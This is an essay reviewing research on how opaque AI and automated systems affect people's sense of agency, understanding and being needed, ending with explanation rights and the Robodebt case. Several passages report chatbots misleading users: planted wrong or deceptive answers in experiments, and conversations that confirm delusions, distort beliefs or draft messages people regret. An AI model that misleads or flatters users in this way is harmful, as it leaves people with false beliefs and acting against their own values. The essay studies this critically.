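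Participants rarely felt that their greater agency extended beyond their own lives. They reported fewer structural gains than gains of other kinds, and they generally did not think that using AI gave them any influence over government, the labour market or the technology itself. Elsa, a German actor and writer, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about where AI was going.

People with unpredictable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and to feel they had gained the most. Angela, another American, was juggling several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister", and said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A young man in Singapore who had long felt in charge of his life used AI often, but for a narrow range of tasks, and reported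 no gain.

The sample limits what the study can establish, because people whom chatbots had disappointed would probably have stopped using them every day, and the researchers were unlikely to meet them. Four of the nine authors work at Google, which sells a chatbot and paid for the research. The other five worked on it at Gemic, a consultancy. The researchers do warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may involve losing abilities that people will need later. Some participants worried about this too. One man who used AI for data analysis had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum.

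### Whether the feeling is accurate

Some reported gains, such as the repaired door, are easy to believe. It is harder to know whether Angela would have left her partner without AI, because the researchers recorded what people thought AI had done for them and had no comparison group. Psychologists have tested a related feeling, the sense of understanding something, and found that people often have it when they don't understand.

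In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they gave step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

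People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general boastfulness cannot fully explain the error. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, the likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Chatbots probably encourage this confusion, since anyone who can type can operate one.

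The illusion is a problem for the superfluity view. Not understanding something can make people feel small only if they notice the gap, and with everyday devices they often don't. The illusion may also help explain why Weber's passenger was so comfortable on the streetcar. But it does not show that such people act badly. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay people's understanding as coarse and full of gaps, then suggests that professional scientists may not be so different, even though science works.

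A second line of research concerns where people think their knowledge is stored. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on searching the internet. In the basic design, some people looked up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered the same questions without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain answers to questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, though they had not looked up anything on those subjects. They also expected pictures of their brains to show more activity.

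The searchers had seemingly mistaken access to information for their own knowledge. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) repeated the finding in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. Their searchers rated their ability to explain things higher than did people who had read the same explanations without searching, so the explanations cannot account for the difference. The same mistake may account for some of Rhonda's 80%. A person who feels more knowledgeable may be counting what the chatbot can tell her, and she would find out how much she knows herself only by managing without it.

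### Right and wrong answers, equally confident

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how a chatbot changes people's answers and their confidence. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

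In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed about four in five of the wrong answers it gave them.

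Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They accept that surrender can be sensible if the system is better than the person.

The four-out-of-five figure exaggerates the damage, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If wrong advice affected only the answers for which people consulted the chatbot, it turned about 27 of every 100 of those answers from right to wrong. That is still a large effect for advice that people were free to ignore and could have checked with simple arithmetic.

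The same figures also partly support the users' view. Overall, people got about 51% of the puzzles right with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. But the chatbot raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and it was not measurably lower among people who had been given more wrong answers.

In another experiment, with 450 people, payment and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without either. But they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. *AI advice suppresses people's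 willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People who received mostly wrong advice, with no reward for accuracy, answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and were more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less.

Daily users have stakes, but they often lack the feedback that would show them AI's errors. Rhonda could see that she had no presentation, but a German lawyer in the same study said that chatbots present wrong results so believably that they are hard to tell from correct ones. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with a deceptive one. People who had not watched the relevant part of a video then got only about 20% of their answers right, yet their confidence stayed roughly the same. Users who say that the benefits of AI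 outweigh its errors are therefore counting only the errors they have noticed.

### Misleading conversations that people like

Experimenters planted the errors in these studies, so the results cannot show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team had an AI model classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

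In one study of AI conversations, researchers called a conversation disempowering if it left someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that did not reflect her own values, or taking actions that went against those values. This differs from a loss of agency, since a person can act effectively on a false belief. Because a transcript seldom reveals what happened next, they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot. It occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe problems of the other two kinds were rarer.

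The model detected signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. In some of these conversations, people had sent messages the chatbot drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

Milder problems were much more common on some topics than on others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband therefore faces much more of this risk than someone who mainly uses it to write code.

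Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential to disempower them, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But they rated conversations well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. Users apparently noticed when a chatbot had given them words that weren't their own, but not when it had misled them.

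The ratings are imperfect evidence, because few people rate their conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that disagreed with them. Still, they are a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that people are in control. Potential disempowerment was more common when there were signs of distress or dependence on the chatbot, and Beacock's participants with the least stable lives felt they had gained the most. The people who feel most empowered may therefore run the greatest risk of being misled. But neither study examined both the feeling and the risk in the same people, and Angela may well be right that her chatbot helped her.

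### Users and subjects

Rhonda uses an opaque chatbot, but she decides when to consult it and what to ask, and she can ignore its answer or try a different chatbot. A woman has less control when an opaque automated system refuses her benefits claim. She did not choose the system, cannot ignore its decision, and may have no practical way to get it changed.

One person can be in both positions. Some of Beacock's participants used chatbots to simplify technical job descriptions so that they could write better applications. An employer might use a very similar model to reject those applications. The applicant understands both systems equally badly, but one helps her apply while the other takes a choice away from her. The ethnography and the British survey experiment covered different people and different questions, so comparing them is rough. But if not understanding a system were enough to make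 people feel that they do not count, daily chatbot users should feel this more than almost anyone.

The superfluity view is therefore more plausible for subjects than for users, and the reverse is true of the outcome view. Hayek's toymaker uses the price system. The evidence that people are comfortable with what they do not understand comes largely from users like him, so we can infer little from it about how someone feels when a system refuses their claim.

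A person who uses an AI tool may feel more in control than she is. It would help her to find out when the tool is wrong, as the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment did when they learned the result of each puzzle. A person subject to an AI system's decisions may already know that she has no control. Better information about the system's accuracy would not give her any, so she needs a way to contest its decisions.

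Using AI can sometimes help people who are subject to others' decisions. A parent in Singapore who used AI to learn about autism said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control", and could now judge whether the clinicians were competent. An appeal is also more useful to someone who knows what to ask, although the chatbot could not make a clinic listen.

People who choose to use AI can later lose that choice. An employer can make a chatbot compulsory, and most British adults in Devlin's survey already doubted that they could avoid AI. Choice can also shrink without anyone imposing AI. Angela said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She can still close the app whenever she likes, but her freedom to do without its advice depends on whether she has anyone else to ask.

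## Whether the harm comes from not understanding or from not being needed

Rhonda and Angela felt more capable without needing to know how their chatbots worked. But Rhonda also ran a business and Angela held several jobs, so other people needed them. According to the superfluity view, people will fare worst if they neither understand the technology nor have a place in the economy that runs on it. Harari's article treats these almost as one condition, but people can suffer from either without the other.

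### Four people

| | The economy needs this person | The economy does not need this person |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the technology | A mechanic who repairs streetcar motors | A programmer whose employer dismissed her after she set up the AI that now writes its code |
| Does not understand it | A nurse who rides the streetcar to a secure job and has no idea what makes it move | A warehouse worker who lost his job to robots and cannot follow the software that handles his benefit claim |

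If people feel superfluous because they do not understand technology, the nurse should feel superfluous and the programmer should not. If they feel superfluous because nobody needs them, the reverse should be true. Under either explanation, the warehouse worker should feel superfluous and the mechanic should not, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Harari's comparison of the workers of 1938 and 2018 has the same problem, because the two groups differ both in whether they understand technology and in whether they are needed.

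### Confusion and deference

The most direct experiments on how confusion affects people concern energy and the economy. *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) reports five studies. In the first, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental ways of generating power, in either plain or technical language. Those who read the technical version trusted the government's energy agencies more than those who read the plain version, by 6.31 to 5.39 on a nine-point scale.

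In the second study, 46 students read about a biofuel and then rated how well various pictures represented the relationship between the government and the public. Those who read the technical version rated pictures of dependence as a better fit. They were also more willing to leave final decisions about energy to politicians rather than scientists and engineers, even though the politicians might have understood biofuel no better than they did.

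In another study, in the spring of 2010, 58 Canadians read a simple or a complex account of how the economy works, then ticked items on a list of 18 things they could do to get by in the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs. Those who read the complex account ticked about five, compared with about seven for the others. Reading about economics doesn't change whether someone can grow food or walk dogs, so the complex account seems to have lowered people's sense of what they could do. Its readers also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more, and were keener to avoid hearing about the economy.

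People avoided information most when the problem was close to them. In a study of 163 Americans who read that either 40 or 240 years of oil remained, those who found the management of natural resources too complex were more inclined to avoid learning how bad the oil situation was, but only if they had read the 40-year figure. Complexity made no clear difference among those who had read the 240-year figure. In a study of 197 Americans in early 2011, the people who felt most affected by the recession were less interested in articles with gloomy or vague titles if they had first read a complex account, but they did not avoid articles with cheerful titles. Shepherd and Kay conclude that people were protecting a comforting belief that the government had things under control.

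If this is right, the superfluity view needs amending. Confusion made people feel less able to act, as the view predicts, but they responded by relying more on the government, not by revolting against it. Such people lose their say because they hand it to the government and then avoid news that might make them want it back.

The evidence for this chain is suggestive at best. The samples were small, the first two effects on trust barely reached statistical significance, and Shepherd and Kay measured everything within minutes of the reading. They acknowledge that they did not follow anyone over time and that some people respond quite differently, as protest movements such as Occupy Wall Street show.

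The British survey experiment on automated government also found something close to the opposite. People who read that nobody could assess the government's AI trusted the government much less. The results probably differ because Shepherd and Kay's participants faced a complicated problem that they could leave to the government, whereas the British participants read that the government's own decisions were impossible to follow and that critics suspected favouritism.

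### Seventy years of survey answers

The American National Election Studies have asked about both feelings since 1952. Respondents say whether they agree that politics and government can seem "so complicated that a person like me can't really understand what's going on", and whether they agree that people like them have no say in what the government does. Political scientists use "internal efficacy" for confidence in one's own understanding and "external efficacy" for the belief that the government responds.

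In 1952 most Americans agreed that politics could seem too complicated, but most also rejected the idea that they had no say. These majorities must have overlapped, which means many people found politics confusing but still thought they had a say. By 1968 noticeably more people said they had no say, but roughly as many as in 1952 found politics too complicated, so growing confusion cannot easily explain the change. Recent years are harder to compare because the survey question changed from whether people agree that politics is too complicated to how often it seems so.

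Falling trust in government also limits how far deference can substitute for understanding. Pew Research Center (2024) reports that 77% of Americans in 1964 trusted Washington to do what was right at least most of the time. That share fell to 53% by late 1972 and was 22% in May 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) found trust still near its historic low. Pew links the early decline to the Vietnam War, Watergate and a worsening economy.

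This is consistent with Shepherd and Kay, because confused people could still trust the government more than other people do while trust falls among everyone. But if confusion has been raising trust, other things have lowered it by much more. People also defer only if they believe somebody competent is in charge, and few Americans seem to believe that. In a survey by IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, only 34% thought that politicians understood the consequences of policies very or somewhat well.

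### Losing a job to a machine

Some software engineers are now in nearly the same position as the programmer in the table. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes practitioners who saw AI take over the core activities that had defined them professionally. They doubted the value of their expertise and whether their remaining work was still the profession they had spent years learning. Health practitioners in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers".

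It hurt the engineers that their employers no longer needed the particular skill they were proud of, even though many still had jobs supervising the AI. Most of what they were losing had nothing to do with a lack of understanding. They could read the code the AI wrote, even if they could not trace how the model had produced it.

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) tested whether people care if a person or a robot takes their job. Their 11 studies covered more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). Of the participants who imagined watching a company replace its staff, 67% preferred that the staff be replaced by people rather than robots. Of those who imagined losing their own job, only 40%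 preferred a human replacement, as Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*.

Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by the different threats posed by robots and human replacements. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so being replaced by a robot hurts their self-worth less. But they also saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future. A cashier who loses her job to a better cashier can hope that another shop will hire her, whereas a machine that does the work more cheaply may make her skills worthless everywhere. When people thought about their own jobs, the threat to their self-worth mattered more than the economic threat, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019).

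The result is some evidence against Günther Anders's view that people feel ashamed beside their machines. It fits Harari's fear of economic irrelevance better. But the studies compare two ways of losing a job, so they cannot show how much losing one hurts. They also predate today's chatbots, and people may compare themselves more readily with a system that writes and argues than with a robot arm.

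*Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), a study from the University of Johannesburg, analysed 1,454 comments from a 2025 Reddit thread that asked people who had lost their jobs to AI what had happened. A program that scores individual words rated 52% of the comments positive, but a program that takes account of context rated only 12% positive and 51% negative. Sarcasm explains much of the gap, as in the comment "Great news, everyone gets to retrain for jobs that do not exist yet!"

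The study found seven themes: betrayal by employers, loss of professional identity, stress from technology, devalued expertise, anxiety about the future, cynicism about adapting, and an insistence on human worth. None of these is mainly about failing to understand AI, though having to learn one complicated system after another can be part of the stress. The Czech news channel ČT24 reports that some of the workers had to train their own replacement and were angry mostly at managers, not at AI. Managers had presented AI as a helper and then used it to replace the workers. Explaining the technology would not have made that less of a betrayal.

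The thread's title invited stories of loss, and some participants had not lost a job but feared they might. Nobody asked the participants whether they understood AI, so their not mentioning it is weak evidence that understanding did not matter.

A comparison within China avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on who chooses to comment. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that manufacturing workers had slightly worse mental health where companies used more robots, while other workers had slightly better mental health. Factory workers probably know more about industrial robots than shop assistants in the same region do, so ignorance is an unlikely cause of the difference. But the effects were tiny, and both groups' ratings of how their overall health had changed fell by similar amounts.

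### From lost work to angry votes

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose work was more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. They measured vulnerability using the jobs that people of a given age, sex, education and region would normally have held. They didn't use people's present jobs because robots might already have pushed some of them out of better ones. The measure doesn't depend on what people knew about robots, so the finding is much more relevant to the fear of not being needed than to the opacity of the technology.

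It also presents a puzzle. Someone who loses income might be expected to vote for a party that promises higher benefits, but radical-right parties often do not promise them. Generous benefits do not seem to prevent the backlash either, according to earlier research that Jacobs (2026) reviews in *What is Work For?*. Jacobs suggests that benefits replace only a worker's pay. The income T* that would persuade someone to give up her job is

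T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

Here M is her pay, N_W is the value she gets from the job's purpose, company and status, and N_NW is the value she would get from these things without the job. Dividing the difference between N_W and N_NW by α, the value to her of a little more income, converts it into money. Suppose a teacher earns £30,000 a year, and what she would miss about teaching is worth £5,000 a year to her. She would need £35,000 a year to stop, so a benefit that replaced only her salary would leave her worse off.

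Jacobs tested this in June and July 2026 with a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, supported by Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. One in five workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay, and the share was much the same among low and high earners. Only 26% of the workers whom Jacobs could classify valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. That figure is probably an underestimate, because Jacobs broke ties in favour of the rarer answer, so a worker who gave both pay and purpose the top rating counted as valuing purpose.

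Most workers would accept less than the teacher to stop working. Half of those who valued their job mainly for its purpose would stop for 80% of their pay or less, and half of those who valued it mainly for money would stop for 70% or less. The second term in the formula is therefore negative for the typical worker, who valued free time more than everything the job offered besides pay. But workers who accept such an offer choose to leave. The survey did not measure what it would take to compensate someone like the dismissed programmer for learning that her employer can do without her.

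The answers about politics fit better with the idea that the harm comes from not being needed. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to think the system was "rigged". Pessimism rose most steeply with expected job harm among those who valued work for its purpose, company or status. People who valued work mainly for pay started out more negative about AI's effect on politics, but their views depended less on what they expected to happen to their industry. These are correlations, and a generally pessimistic person may expect bad outcomes from both AI and politicians.

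### How to tell the two causes apart

On present evidence, people feel superfluous mostly because they are not needed, while their loss of control comes more from not understanding the technology. Engineers came to doubt their worth in a field they knew thoroughly, whereas daily chatbot users often felt more capable with a technology they could not explain. Confusion made people feel helpless in Shepherd and Kay's experiments, but nothing in them suggests that anyone felt unwanted. None of these studies measured both causes in the same people, so a more exact division would be a guess.

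Ordinary surveys would struggle to separate the harm of not understanding technology from the harm of not being needed, since people who understand technology often have safer jobs. *AI as a threat?*, an analysis of online discussions from 2009 to 2024, found that professionals who often use mathematics and problem-solving worried less about losing their jobs to AI. This may be because they understood AI better or because employers still wanted them. But *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* suggests that highly skilled workers might fear replacement more because they read more about it.

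An experiment could separate the effect of not understanding from the effect of not being needed by varying each one independently. Suppose 200 clinics are about to introduce software that books appointments. Researchers pick half of the clinics at random and teach their receptionists thoroughly how the software works. The other receptionists get equally long training in something unrelated, so that the attention alone cannot explain any difference. In a separate random draw from all 200 clinics, the researchers pick half to guarantee their receptionists' jobs and have the software refer every difficult case to them. About 50 clinics then have both measures, 50 have only the software training, 50 have only the job guarantee and referrals, and 50 have neither.

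A year later, the researchers ask the receptionists how needed they feel and how much say they have. They also count how often the receptionists challenge the software and whether they voted. On a scale from 1 to 7, feeling needed might, for example, average 5.5 with both measures, 5.0 with only the guarantee, 3.0 with only the training and 2.5 with neither. Training would then have added 0.5 points and the guarantee 2.5, so lack of understanding would be a minor cause of feeling unneeded. Training might matter more than the guarantee for how much say the receptionists feel they have.

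The design would also show whether the two causes depend on each other. Training might help only receptionists whose jobs are safe. Those without a job guarantee might even feel worse after training, because they would know how little the clinic needs them.

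## Whether experts can understand a system on everyone else's behalf

The receptionists in that imagined experiment could learn how one booking program works, but as Langdon Winner pointed out, nobody can understand everything they rely on. One compromise between the two views is that most people do not need to understand a system as long as someone they can trust does. Airline passengers, for example, rely on engineers and inspectors who know the aircraft.

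### When it is rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on experts. He listed beliefs for which he didn't have the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. Suppose a cardiologist has good reasons to believe that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient cannot assess those reasons, but she can have good reasons to believe that he has them, because she knows about his training and knows that other doctors recommend him. Her knowledge is evidence about the cardiologist and adds nothing to the medical case that the heartbeat is harmless.

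Hardwig thought that a rational patient not only may defer to her cardiologist but ought to. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. She can raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's expertise can tell whether they are good, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. Hardwig admitted that this undermines people's intellectual independence. Asking other doctors about the cardiologist does not restore it, because the patient then relies on them too.

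Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places analysed it to find and measure 47 rare events. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Deference is rational only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence, the experts are honest, and the layperson can find out who the experts are. However, she can usually spot only the more obvious frauds. Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to someone who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument itself. If even the best experts disagree, she has to suspend judgment or choose on some basis other than reason.

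Hardwig's argument is also about what to believe, not who should decide. A patient can accept everything her cardiologist tells her about her heart and still refuse an operation. Similarly, a welfare claimant can defer to experts about how a program works without agreeing to let it decide her claim.

### When the experts do not understand either

Machine learning makes it doubtful that the chain of trust ends with someone who understands the system, because what Müller calls standard and deep opacity affect experts too. The 99 physicists understood their work between them, but no group of experts fully understands a large neural network. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may replace a model within weeks, before a reviewer could finish examining it.

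When experts don't understand a system, testing it can replace understanding fairly well for claims about its overall performance, but much less well for claims about one person's case. A careful trial can show whether a program finds tumours reliably, as Alex John London argued. But a trial showing that a bank's program predicts defaults well is only indirect evidence that the bank was right to reject a particular borrower, who may be one of the program's mistakes.

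Testing limits how strong even claims about overall performance can be. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A run of 1,000 successes with no failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a thousand. An agency that used the system for a million decisions could still make up to 3,000 serious mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the agency's cases resemble the test cases. An engineer who understands a bridge can work out how it would bear a load that nobody has tried, instead of having to guess from earlier tests.

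Outside evaluation helps meet Hardwig's honesty condition, because a company has a reason to exaggerate how well its own product works. People have better grounds for trusting an evaluator who chooses the test cases, does not depend on the company for money and is free to publish bad results. They can also check these things without understanding the technology.

Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, have more faith in the trained judgment of people who use opaque systems. In one of their examples, a security program wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. The operator watches the video, sees that the man has no weapon and does nothing. The operator can catch the error because he or she has evidence that does not come from the program. Even an official with good judgment cannot do this if she receives only a risk score for a claimant, because she has nothing to compare it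 with.

### The case for a right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to an explanation of a system, not just an assurance that it works. She based this right on "informed self-advocacy," people's ability to pursue and defend their own interests within institutions. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people and are hard to leave, such as a welfare office.

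People need explanations partly to plan. Someone who hopes to get a mortgage in three years has to know what lenders look for. People also need explanations to defend themselves after a decision, since a person who does not know why an office turned her down cannot show that it made a mistake. Vredenburgh therefore argued that people should be told which rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules. Neither requires a full account of how the system works. Her argument also implies that deferring to experts does not remove the need for these reasons. An expert can assure a claimant that the system is accurate, but a lawyer who argues her case still has to know why the decision went against her.

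One objection is that explanations may require a less accurate system, reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. If a lender announced that it favoured people with three credit cards, many applicants would soon get three cards just to improve their chances. Vredenburgh thought these drawbacks were tolerable, and the risk of cheating depends on the rule. A lender that rewards people for paying their bills on time should benefit if more of them do so.

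John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose reasoning is often obscure. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of how a program works, but it is weaker against Vredenburgh, because public officials too often have to give reasons for their decisions, even if nobody can observe their reasoning directly.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation relies on individuals, most of whom lack the time and expertise to use it. An explanation of one woman's rejection also cannot show her that the system rejects women more often than similar men. Their objection is hard to answer if explanations are the only safeguard, but it has less force if auditors look for such patterns across all the cases while individuals use explanations to contest their own.

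### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor.

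The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can often work this out, even for a neural network it does not understand, by changing the inputs and running the program again. This would help her plan, but it would not tell her whether the rule was justified.

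If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. As a compromise, the law has an official examine the secret on the customer's behalf.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing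 the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define them, to as late as December 2027. Until those rules applied, it would be less clear which decisions people could ask about.

The Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, though one of the best-documented failures of automated government involved such software.

### Robodebt: a simple sum that nobody could get corrected

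In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. When the government had no fortnightly figures, it divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

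Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and hid it.

The department applied this calculation to Deanna Amato, who had worked at a café and received a student benefit for part of the financial year 2011–12. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the department divided her annual earnings of $24,811 by 366 days to get $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure in place of the income she had reported each fortnight and concluded that she owed $2,924.28, plus a penalty. The debt was more than the two payments she had received for those weeks, which came to $2,882.20, partly because the department had counted a fortnight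 for which it had paid her nothing.

Anyone who can do long division could follow this method, but the people it affected often did not know that the department was using it. Richard Glenn, Australia's acting ombudsman, investigated their complaints in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He found that the department's early letters asked people to "confirm" their income and left out the number of the helpline that could have assisted them. A casual security guard accepted the annual figure online because it was correct, not realising that the department would average it. The department raised a debt of $3,777.43 against him, which it later reduced to zero.

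People who did understand the problem often could not prove their case. Some needed payslips from several years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. The department could legally require employers to supply the information but had stopped doing so under the new system. This change was one of the main sources of savings, and it helped the department plan for about 783,000 reviews in a year instead of about 20,000. One woman, whose debt of $5,874.53 also eventually fell to zero, asked whether the department could contact her former employer and reported being told that this was her responsibility.

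Amato did not know she had a debt until January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. The department had been writing to an address she had left in 2014. When she telephoned, an officer checked the debt, corrected the extra fortnight and averaged her income again, which left a debt of $2,504.42. The department sent her a schedule of its calculations, and she agreed to a payment plan. It did not ask her employer and bank for their records until after she sued, and the records arrived within two weeks. The department then found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 in another.

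The schedule explained how the department had reached its figure, but it did not show that the department had no legal basis for treating an average as her income in a particular fortnight. She needed Vredenburgh's other kind of explanation, an account of what justified the rule, but no good justification existed.

Many experts understood the problem with robodebt. In ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social security scholar Peter Whiteford says that people had long known that many benefit recipients have unstable earnings. Amy Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law, and that it continued despite many tribunal decisions against income averaging. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed,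 but the tribunal did not routinely publish them, so other claimants could not easily learn that it had ruled against the method.

Outside evaluation did not stop the scheme either. Glenn criticised the department for never having estimated how many debts were too high, and recommended many improvements. But he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and did not call for an end to averaging, which continued for another two and a half years. He had concentrated on whether people could use the system and whether it calculated correctly, when the more important question was whether the government was allowed to make that calculation.

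In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court ruled in Amato's case that the department had nothing that could support its conclusion that she owed a debt. "You can feel so small and helpless next to the government," she said afterwards, according to ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. This is the feeling that the superfluity view describes, but the technology was simple. The opacity came from an institution that did not tell people what it was doing and made them prove it wrong. The government later reduced the averaged debts to zero, and it settled a class action in 2020.

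The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have those decisions reviewed, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. It also recommended a legal duty to help the ombudsman with investigations, since an outside evaluator can do little if officials withhold what they know.

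### What explanations change in practice

Explanations could make experts better at overseeing AI, which would help everyone who relies on those experts. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 entries to a health challenge. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others saw both the recommendation and the AI's written reasons for it.

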